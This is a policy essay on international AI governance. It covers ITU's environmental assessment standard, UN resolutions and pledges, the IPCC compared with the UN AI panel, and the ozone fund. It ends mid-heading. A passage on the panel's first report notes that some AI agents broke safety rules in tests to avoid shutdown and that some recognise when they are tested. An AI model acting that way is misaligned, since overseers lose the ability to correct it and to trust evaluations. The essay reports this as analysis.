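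ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), approved in February as standard L.1801, provides a common method for assessing single AI systems. It applies life cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. It also draws on an older ITU method for estimating AI's effects in other sectors, such as the fuel a delivery firm saves by planning better routes. Such savings are much less certain than an electricity bill because they depend on a guess about how the firm would have planned its routes without AI.

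The L.1801 standard does not cover adding up AI's impact for a region, a country or the world. A government that wants a national total would have to find the AI systems on its territory, obtain comparable figures for each and avoid counting a shared data centre twice. L.1801 provides a common method for inventories, but not the other two things that make them useful: companies do not have to report regularly or let an outside expert check the result.

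Most supporters of the work on L.1801 came from telecommunications. ITU lists China Telecom, China Unicom, ZTE, Nokia, Orange, China's State Grid, Colombia and ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator. The list includes none of the large American AI developers, although they hold much of the data that the method requires. ITU kept in contact with other standards bodies, including the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which reduces the risk that different standards will produce incompatible footprints for the same model.

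The Coalition for Sustainable AI that France, UNEP and ITU launched in Paris is also working on common methods. It started with over 100 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries, according to EIN Presswire's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). A related ITU-led project is to develop standard measures of AI's energy and water use and carbon emissions in three phases. One obstacle is a shortage of people who understand both AI and environmental assessment, according to the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026). UNEP could help by training government statisticians or lending experts, which is closer to its usual work than writing test procedures for computer chips.

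### The UN Environment Assembly's resolution

Kenya proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which governments adopted in Nairobi on 12 December 2025 as resolution 7/9. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that the country's environment minister, Deborah Barasa, did not want data centres to come to Africa on what she called the "old extractive model", in which poorer countries supply cheap land and water while others capture the value.

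Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *OECPR-7 and UNEA-7* (2025), a record of the talks, lists three requests to UNEP: to use AI in its own work, with human oversight; to explore AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts and publish an information report; and to help governments and others exchange experience voluntarily. All three are "subject to the availability of resources", so UNEP must find the money first. None of them involves collecting figures from companies or checking them.

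In earlier drafts, UNEP was to explore the effects of AI systems "across their lifecycle", which would have covered mining minerals and disposing of old hardware as well as running data centres. Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the EU supported the phrase. Annotated drafts show that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete it, and the final text doesn't contain it.

Negotiators also removed references to AI's energy and water consumption, but it is less clear at whose request. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many delegates found a passage on water efficiency and reducing AI's energy and water impacts too prescriptive and worried that it would quickly become outdated, but it does not name their countries. Others replied that both impacts were already well documented. Devex's *Governments adopt UNEA-7 resolution on critical minerals and metals* describes the AI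 resolution as dealing with energy, water and land use, which fits the debate better than the final text.

The resolution nearly failed over funding. Saudi Arabia and Iran insisted that money should mainly flow from developed to developing countries, while Britain and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. In the compromise, governments encourage partnerships and more investment in AI for sustainable development, but no developed country has to pay. The United States had stepped back from negotiating any of the Assembly's texts, as Nation reported, and complained that they strayed from the Assembly's core mandate.

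The EU co-sponsored the resolution in the end. In the Council of the EU's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025), EU officials told member governments that the final version was less ambitious than Kenya's proposal but still gave UNEP a clear mandate. They have a point, because UNEP can include the environmental impact of mining for computer chips in its report even without the word "lifecycle" in the resolution. But a government that dislikes the result can now argue that the Assembly considered this wording and rejected it, and UNEP depends on voluntary contributions to do the work. The Assembly next meets in December 2027.

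### The Secretary-General's appeal to companies

On 23 June 2026, at London Climate Action Week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which did not require governments to agree on a text. He asked the major AI companies to publish the full environmental impacts of their systems and to power all their data centres with renewable energy by 2030. He drew on a report that the UN University's water institute had published earlier that month, according to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026).

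The report, by Aczel, Madani and colleagues, covers the carbon, water and land footprints of AI's energy use. Comparing all three is useful because a power source that is better on one measure can be worse on another. For example, switching a data centre from gas to electricity from energy crops may lower its reported carbon emissions but greatly increase its land footprint.

A company can already claim to run on renewable energy by buying enough certificates, so Guterres's 2030 goal means little unless the disclosure he also requested shows where and when the company used electricity and what the local grid emitted. The initiative is meant to make impacts comparable across companies, which would require all of them to use the same method and boundaries. Guterres cannot compel them to do so, and after his term ends on 31 December 2026, it will be up to his successor to continue the requests.

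Kaveh Madani, who led the report, defended the initiative as an opportunity for the industry. He thinks that nobody can properly manage what they don't measure, and that disclosure would let companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI's footprint, some of which he blames on disinformation. Disclosure could plausibly help a company whose data centres use less water than the neighbours fear, but companies with worse numbers have an incentive to withhold the figures the public most needs.

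The Green Screen Coalition also considers transparency crucial, but not "a silver bullet". It wants governments to cap the energy demand of data centres or temporarily stop new ones, and it wants an end to contracts for AI that helps companies find oil. Disclosure does not oblige anyone to build less, but it can work if someone with power over the company uses the information. Some Amazon shareholders are already concerned about data centres, according to The Korea Times. A town council could use a water-use figure to refuse a permit, though the figure may make no difference if the council has already decided in favour of the data centre.

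### The Antalya AI Pledge

Turkey and ITU launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November 2026, in the second week of COP31. It was separate from the text that nearly 200 governments were negotiating there, so it did not need their agreement. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, lists its four areas:

- powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably, with more low- and zero-emission electricity, better energy and water efficiency, and a better fit with the grid
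- designing, managing or buying AI responsibly across its life cycle, including the reuse of hardware
- assessing and reporting AI's environmental impacts with standard methods
- providing money and technical infrastructure for the use of AI in climate action, particularly in poorer countries and small island states

The life cycle disappeared from the Nairobi resolution but returned a year later in the Antalya AI pledge, which is voluntary for governments. Non-government endorsers must choose at least one commitment from an annex. The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), an article from the paper's automated newsroom, quotes the pledge's statement that its objectives "create no new obligations". Endorsers are to review progress at each climate conference from COP32 in late 2027 until 2030.

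Only 11 governments had joined by early December 2026: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. The US and Chinese governments had not. Even Turkey was missing from the first list, as was Australia, which presided over COP31's formal negotiations.

Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign at the launch. Its cloud division said that clean electricity made up 73.6% of the supply to the data centres it had built itself, according to udn's *COP31／首份AI氣候承諾正式公布 台企觀望中、美中政府都缺席*, a Taiwanese report on the launch. The figure does not cover data centres that Alibaba rents. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development also signed, but its signature does not bind its members, which include Amazon, Google and Meta.

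On 16 November, 73 of the 80 endorsers were companies, universities and other organisations outside government. According to udn's count, 47 of these promised to train people in AI, 32 to ask their suppliers to disclose environmental impacts, only 18 (about a quarter) to disclose the impacts of their own AI, and seven to provide money.

This is partly because many endorsers have little to disclose. A university that uses a commercial chatbot has no data centre to measure, and training may be the most useful thing it can offer. Asking suppliers for figures could matter more than publishing its own, if enough customers asked the same cloud company. But the university can only pass on what the supplier tells it, and the largest American suppliers had not signed.

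In the Turkish report *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor*, Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels warns that the Antalya AI pledge may give big technology companies a green seal of approval without making them deal with the climate impact of their infrastructure. She sees no convincing evidence that AI will benefit the climate, and wants European governments to reconsider their plans for more data centres. Evan Tachovsky, chief data and AI officer at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, is less critical. He believes the pledge sets the right direction but lacks accountability mechanisms, and the institute regards the first stocktake at COP32 as a chance to add some.

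ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, told udn that he was happy with the signatories and that the aim was to start a movement. ITU can keep approaching the missing cloud companies because several are already members. But an earlier ITU initiative suggests that having many signatories is not enough. ITU reported that over 1,000 governments, companies and other organisations endorsed a declaration on green digital action at COP29 in 2024. Two years later, most of the large AI companies still declined to sign a voluntary pledge on the same subject.

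A separate set of guidelines at COP31 was stricter on disclosure. The guidelines, from a climate information initiative co-chaired by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil, ask AI companies to publish their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints under common standards that allow independent verification. Companies should also disclose whether they supply AI for finding or extracting fossil fuels, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*. The guidelines encourage governments to make environmental disclosure compulsory. They are not binding either, but a legislature could copy their disclosure requests into law more easily than a menu of voluntary commitments.

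### Lessons for disclosing dangerous capabilities

AI companies also decide how much to publish about dangerous things their models can do, such as helping someone attack a computer network, and their record here is mixed as well. Companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. By the deadline in February 2025, six had fully kept their commitments, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That is a better result than in Antalya, where most of the big developers never signed, but a company can publish a framework without disclosing any test results.

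Footprint accounting shows why a disclosure rule should specify the conditions of a measurement before requiring the result. A data centre operator can truthfully report zero emissions after buying certificates. Similarly, if a model completes a simulated attack on a hospital's network in 30 of 100 attempts with its safeguards off and in none with them on, a company can truthfully report only the zero. Readers need both attack results, because an attacker might find a way around the safeguards. The rule should also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. Otherwise they will be left out of the figures, much as rented data centres are.

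The comparison is weaker for checking results. A reviewer can check a data centre's reported electricity use against the utility's meter readings, but no instrument measures a dangerous capability directly. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given it too few attempts. An outside reviewer of capability tests would therefore need access to the model to repeat some of them, whereas an inventory reviewer can do a lot with documents and arithmetic.

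Dangerous capabilities also can't be added up the way emissions can. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whichever data centre caused it, so an industry-wide total is useful. A total or average for dangerous capabilities would hide the one model that can help with a biological weapon among 20 that cannot.

Publishing a model's exact answers about a virus could help someone make a weapon. Publishing a company's water bill does not carry that risk, although the company may consider it a trade secret. The inventory system offers a partial solution, since its reviewers can examine confidential industrial data that governments leave out of their public reports. Similarly, an AI company could publish a summary and show the dangerous details only to a safety institute.

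The timetable for national emissions inventories would be too slow for AI models. Industrialised countries normally report their emissions more than a year after the year ends, and the delay does limited harm because CO2 builds up over decades. But millions of people can be using a model within days of its release, so its developer would have to disclose the test results to reviewers before releasing it.

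## Scientific assessment: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Governments rely on the IPCC, which UNEP helped to set up, to assess how much warming carbon dioxide emissions will cause and who will suffer from it. The IPCC finished its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. UNEP's role in the IPCC is probably the best example of an environmental agency helping to base international rules on science, and people concerned about AI have wanted to copy the IPCC for years. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and others called for a panel on AI safety inspired by the IPCC. The UN has had an AI panel since February 2026, but it works very differently from the IPCC.

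### From published studies to an agreed sentence

Three working groups each write one of the main parts of an IPCC assessment, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report combines the three parts. The work begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and the member governments approve its chapters and topics, so governments help to choose the questions that the assessment addresses. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose from the nominees.

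IPCC authors send their first draft to outside experts and their second to both experts and governments. They must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they have dealt with each one properly. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments, or over 300 per author.

Finally, government delegates meet to approve, line by line, the summary for policymakers, which is usually a few dozen pages long. Each sentence goes up on a screen, and any delegate can object or suggest new wording. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The chair normally moves on only when nobody objects. Governments accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without negotiating its text.

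The IPCC uses fixed terms to show how sure it is of its findings. It rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. If it can estimate a probability, it uses a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. For example, it concluded in 2021 that people had likely warmed the planet by between 0.8 and 1.3°C by the 2010s. A minister who knows the scale can tell that there was up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lay outside this range.

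### The price of government approval

A government that has approved an IPCC summary line by line can't easily disown its findings later. IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice relied mainly on IPCC reports in its 2025 opinion on what states must do about climate change, according to the Hindustan Times article *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

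But governments can also use the approval session to remove findings they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they deleted several graphs from the summary on cutting emissions because the graphs grouped countries by income. Some developing countries feared others would use the grouping against them in climate negotiations. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

The IPCC process is also slow. The sixth assessment cycle began in 2015, and its last report came out in 2023. The Paris Agreement's global stocktake, a review of whether countries are collectively doing enough, takes place every five years, while IPCC cycles last about seven. A task group spent two years looking for a way to align them and ended its work in 2020 without agreeing on one.

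Most IPCC authors used to come from rich countries. Developing countries and the former communist economies together supplied 37% of the authors selected for the fifth assessment and 44% for the sixth. For the seventh, now under way, authors come equally from developed and developing countries, according to Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist who helps to lead the working group on impacts. But researchers in poorer countries still publish far fewer of the studies that the authors assess.

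The imbalance also appears in the approval sessions. The IPCC pays for one delegate from each developing country, and governments have discussed paying for two. The secretariat estimated that adding the second delegate could raise the cost of completing the seventh assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, a summary of reporting by Climate Home News. At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave to catch flights while others were still negotiating.

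### The dispute at COP31

In Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. They mainly disagree about whether all three reports should be ready by November 2028, when the second global stocktake ends at the COP33 climate conference. Delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a development advocacy group, describes them.

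| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

There is little disagreement about the physical science report, which would be ready by May 2028 under every version of the timetable. But Bomzan notes that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so the other two reports would come too late for it even on the fastest timetable. They could still inform the political decisions at COP33.

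Small island states, the least developed countries and European countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and several others prefer 2029 for the reports on adaptation and on cutting emissions. Russia, Saudi Arabia and China argued at COP31 in Antalya that a compressed schedule could prevent scientists from developing countries from taking part properly (allAfrica, 2026). The IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would give them about three years. Reviewers in a small ministry would have to read three long reports within months.

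Many of the poorest countries want the earlier date, although both sides claim to be protecting poorer countries. Sukumar also thinks countries in the Global South would benefit from having the adaptation report before COP33, although India's government prefers 2029. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors promised in an open letter to keep working promptly, and argued that an assessment cannot inform decisions that governments have already made.

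COP31 could not settle the date because the IPCC's members decide it. The conference closed without an overall political agreement, mainly because of disputes over fossil fuels and finance, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). In early December, the IPCC's members met online and agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off talks on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

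The budget was in doubt because the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left in January 2026. It had contributed an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden. The panel now receives about 3.5 million Swiss francs a year in contributions. Its chair, Jim Skea, warned that this must rise above 5.8 million for its finances to be sound, unless it cuts spending sharply. A few governments can delay an assessment for years by withholding agreement, and one large donor can endanger it by leaving.

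### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN AI panel avoids much of this because governments do not approve its findings. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are to publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and they can also write shorter briefs on single topics.

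More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel on AI. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. UNDP, UNEP and the World Bank were not among the reviewers.

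The consensus of August 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the US delegate also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

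UN staff cannot be members of the AI panel. This excludes employees of UNDP and UNEP, and probably those of the World Bank, which is formally a specialised agency of the UN. The rule is sensible because a UNDP employee would have an interest in whether the panel praised or criticised UNDP's AI projects. But it also means that staff who have seen AI fail in a benefits office can contribute only from outside, for example through the informal consultations with experts that the rules allow.

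The UN did not reserve any seats for development or environmental science. The open call invited specialists in applying AI to climate and the social sciences, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, but the UN describes the members' backgrounds only as technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. The panel lists its members by country rather than by field, so the number of development and environmental specialists depends on who counts as one. Vipin Kumar, for example, is an American computer scientist who has long used machine learning to study climate and environmental data. Probably very few members trained in environmental science or development economics.

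The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat. ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office, the peacekeeping department and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) supplied rapporteurs for the first report. UNIDO, which promotes industry in poorer countries, was the only development agency among them. The UN University lent editors. The secretariat helps with logistics and drafting but does not direct the science, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

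The agencies have a clearer role after publication. The Assembly encourages UN bodies to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build their AI skills and institutions. For example, UNDP could use a finding about unsafe AI answers in Swahili to design a training course, even though it had no part in writing the finding.

### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), to give it its full name, published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. Members had met in person once, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven domains:

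- AI science and where it may be heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel discusses development in most of the report. It treats the AI divide as both unequal access to the technology and unequal influence over how it develops. It cites a UN trade and development report that found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Most governments cannot inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and the panel suggests national and regional safety institutes as one remedy.

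One of the panel's examples is a system that translated "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "You have been given intravenous insecticides". Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. A more successful example comes from India, where AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. UNDP and the World Bank have also argued that results depend on the institutions around a system. The panel draws on a World Bank report to explain why access to AI does not by itself bring economic benefits.

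The panel admits that its evidence is weakest where the agencies work. Most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal employment, and the panel warns that policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The environment gets much less attention. It shares a domain with security, where one paragraph covers electricity, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste without estimating the size of any of them. The panel considers the impacts significant, growing and uneven, with disproportionate harm in the Global South. It also lists the lack of standard measurement and reporting as a gap in the evidence. ITU had approved its L.1801 standard five months earlier, but no company has to use it. The panel plans a separate brief on AI and the environment, which could use UNEP's forthcoming information report on the same subject.

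The panel is much more forthright about catastrophic risk. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that some have broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they behave in use. The panel is less certain about biological weapons, finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents but that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood".

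At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said in a statement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). This claim is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, though news reports can easily confuse the two.

### The International AI Safety Report

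Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. About 100 independent experts contribute to it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers have the final say over the content, so governments do not approve the text as they do at the IPCC.

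The first full edition, in January 2025, had a section on the global divide in AI research and another on risks to the environment. The environmental section described AI as a moderate but rapidly growing source of emissions. The second edition, in February 2026, gave neither topic its own section. It concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy were the only broad social risks with their own sections.

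The reduced scope makes sense for a report on AI safety in the narrow sense, because it leaves more of the limited time for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, where few other bodies bring the evidence together. But a minister who reads only this report could get the impression that data centres stopped being a problem in 2026, when only the list of topics had changed. An international assessment of AI's environmental footprint is now more likely to appear in the UN panel's planned brief.

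The two projects overlap on catastrophic risk. The UN panel cites the Safety Report on several important points, including the complaint that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Because of this reliance, the same warning appearing in both does not amount to two independent confirmations.

### Should there be an IPCC for AI?

The most obvious objection to an IPCC for AI is that it would be too slow. Experts started work on the IPCC's seventh climate assessment in August 2025, and their first report is due in spring 2028 at the earliest, about 33 months later. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for 33 months, the tasks would become about 26 times longer at the slower rate and about 300 times longer at the faster one. Nobody knows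 whether the trend will hold that long, but an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that most people had stopped using.

Supporters can reply that an assessment doesn't have to take so long. The UN panel finished its first report in about three months, and its first full report should be ready for the UN's AI governance meeting in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's summary. The Safety Report also published two short updates in late 2025, between its yearly editions. Frequent short reports suit AI better because a new model can change the evidence within a week, whereas climate scientists need long records to detect a trend.

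Working quickly also makes errors easier to miss. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the preliminary report is out, while IPCC authors have to answer their reviewers before publication. According to the panel's summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, with 1940 as the baseline. A reviewer might have caught the discrepancy. It is small, but a government that dislikes the panel could use it to question the rest of the report.

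Secrecy is harder to solve. Climate scientists in Nairobi and Boston can download the same temperature records, but AI researchers can see a company's internal test results only if the company shares them. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. The panel is limited to synthesising existing research and has no right to demand documents, so it can usefully report that evidence is missing but can't obtain it.

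One response is to let safety institutes test the models and publish enough for the panel to assess. This would work only if AI companies gave the institutes access, and most of the leading companies are in the United States, whose government voted against the panel's membership. The IPCC has survived American withdrawal because climate data come from many countries, but an AI panel would know much less about its subject without cooperation from American companies.

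Critics also doubt that AI researchers agree on enough for a panel to assess. Climate scientists share a well-tested physical theory, but AI researchers disagree about whether an advanced system would ever resist human control, and partly about what would count as evidence. The UN panel, for example, cites a theoretical paper from 2015 to support its claim that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but a paper that old cannot show what methods exist in 2026. An official-looking consensus might give such a claim more authority than the research justifies.

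The IPCC did useful work before the science of climate change was settled. In 1990 it told governments that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations, and governments agreed on a climate treaty anyway. It has also found a way to report severe but uncertain outcomes. In 2021 it wrote that a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and labelled this "low confidence" because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough.

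The UN panel could adopt this practice immediately. Its mandate includes recording disagreements, but its first report has no common scale of confidence. The report states that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%, based on one article, in much the same tone as findings with far more research behind them. On loss of control, the panel might assign high confidence to the finding that some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and low confidence to any estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. A ministry could then prepare for loss of control without believing that it is likely.

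The IPCC's main strength, that governments accept its findings as their own, would be harder to copy. Line-by-line approval would give the United States and China a chance to delete sentences about their own companies, and the dispute over the seventh assessment shows how long a determined minority can delay the work. Governments can do without such approval if they trust the scientists, as they have with the ozone treaty's assessment panels. The AI panel has not yet earned that trust, and a government can ignore its conclusions with little political consequence.

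Adopting the IPCC's scoping stage might be a reasonable compromise. Governments would agree on the questions, and the panel would answer them without negotiating the wording with them. A group of African governments could ask for an assessment of safeguards in their languages, and UNDP could supply evidence for it. The panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states. The General Assembly can also revise the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that begins in September 2027, and governments that want more control over the findings can ask for it then.

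## Paying for compliance: the ozone fund and proposals for AI

The experts who advise governments on protecting the ozone layer also estimate what it will cost poorer countries to follow the rules. A fund pays part of that cost, and UNDP, UNEP and the World Bank help spend the money. This is the clearest case of development and environmental agencies working within an international regime against a global threat, so it is a useful standard for judging proposals for a global AI fund.

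The regime is based on the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to end the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known were CFCs, which manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries had caused little of the damage and feared that substitutes would be expensive. China and India joined only after governments agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund.

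### From a deadline to a grant

The treaty sets a separate timetable for each group of chemicals. Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in July 1999 at the average level of 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and stop in 2010. Richer countries had to stop in 1996. A developing country gets the later dates only if it used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person a year.

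Every three years, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a standing group of experts, estimates how much money these countries will need. The treaty's member governments then settle the total. Richer countries contribute in proportion to their UN dues, but no country pays more than 22%, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

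An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven richer countries decides which projects get the money. In 2025 the developing members were Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo, and the richer members were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States. The committee normally works by consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so donors and recipients cannot outvote each other.

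Four implementing agencies then prepare and run the projects with the government concerned. They include UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which has received more project money than UNDP. Some richer countries also run projects themselves and count the cost towards their contributions. The Multilateral Fund (2025) gives the totals since 1991:

| Agency | Money approved for projects | Fees for the agency |
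|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $1,232 million | $131 million |
| UNIDO | $986 million | $130 million |
| UNDP | $969 million | $134 million |
| UNEP | $465 million | $38 million |
| Richer countries' own agencies | $183 million | $18 million |

The World Bank has handled large jobs such as closing chemical production in China. UNDP and UNIDO convert factories and run national phase-out plans. UNEP mostly trains officials and supports national ozone units, the small government offices that license imports and collect data. The agencies' fees, nearly 12% on top of the project money, give them a steady income and an interest in continuing the work.

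TEAP has separate technical committees to judge the substitutes used in refrigeration, foam, fire suppression and other applications. Many committee members have worked in these industries. An engineer who designs compressors can tell governments whether a new refrigerant will damage one, but her employer may profit from her answer. That is a reason to have several engineers on the committee and to leave the decision to governments.

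### A grant for one refrigerator factory

Suppose a company in a developing country makes refrigerators for shops and uses 80 tonnes of HFCs a year. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them under the same treaty. The company wants to switch to propane. Because propane is flammable, the company needs new filling equipment, gas detectors and ventilation, which will cost $1.0 million in total.

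Suitable compressors and other parts will cost the company $150,000 more a year. It will save $50,000 a year on refrigerant, so its running costs will rise by $100,000 a year. The Executive Committee decides how long to cover the extra running costs, in this case two years. The grant is therefore $1.0 million plus two times $100,000, or $1.2 million. After the two years, the company bears the extra cost or passes it on to its customers.

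The committee also limits what it pays for each kilogram of HFCs. The grant works out at $15 per kilogram, below the $16.50 limit for commercial refrigeration. If the company made household refrigerators, the limit would be $13.76 and the grant could not exceed about $1.1 million. Small firms can get more per kilogram because they spread the cost of equipment over fewer refrigerators.

Other rules prevent companies from exploiting the fund. In most developing countries, the fund does not pay for converting production capacity added after 1 January 2020, since a company could otherwise build an HFC factory to collect money for converting it. It also does not pay for the share of a factory owned by a multinational from a richer country.

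Governments had asked the committee to finish these cost rules for HFCs within two years of the Kigali meeting. The committee began discussing them in 2017 and took seven years to agree on most of them, in December 2024, even though it had decades of experience, a list of chemicals and a price for most of the equipment.

Countries that use very small amounts of HFCs get simpler terms. A country that used less than 15 tonnes a year for servicing equipment can receive $135,000 to meet its first reduction target. It still has to show that it needs the money, but nobody calculates the extra cost for each workshop that repairs air conditioners.

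### Results in money and tonnes

By 2025 governments had pledged $5.1 billion, the committee had approved $4.5 billion and the agencies had spent $3.9 billion. Projects in 144 countries had removed 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and use, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. An ODP tonne is the amount of a chemical that does as much harm to the ozone layer as one tonne of CFC-11. The approved money comes to about $8,800 per ODP tonne, a slight overestimate because some of it went to reducing HFCs.

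By mid-2025, projects had removed 498,605 ODP tonnes, slightly more than the planned 488,766. The fund was not the only cause of these good results. The treaty also bans trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and some substitutes became cheaper than CFCs. The fund claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions for $0.07 per tonne of CO2, but it seems to attribute every tonne avoided in developing countries to its own spending.

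TEAP most recently estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, almost a third less than for the previous three years. The rest is left over from earlier budgets, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat considers the total adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates did not.

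Both sides may have a point. In 2025 the committee approved projects worth $138 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), although a third of its three-year budget was $322 million. In a briefing to the committee, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called this sort of underspending a missed opportunity (EIA (2025)). At the 2025 pace, $695 million would last about five years. But many countries are only starting their HFC plans, most of them must cut HFCs by 10% by 2029, and the committee approved $111 million at a single meeting in July 2026.

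### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

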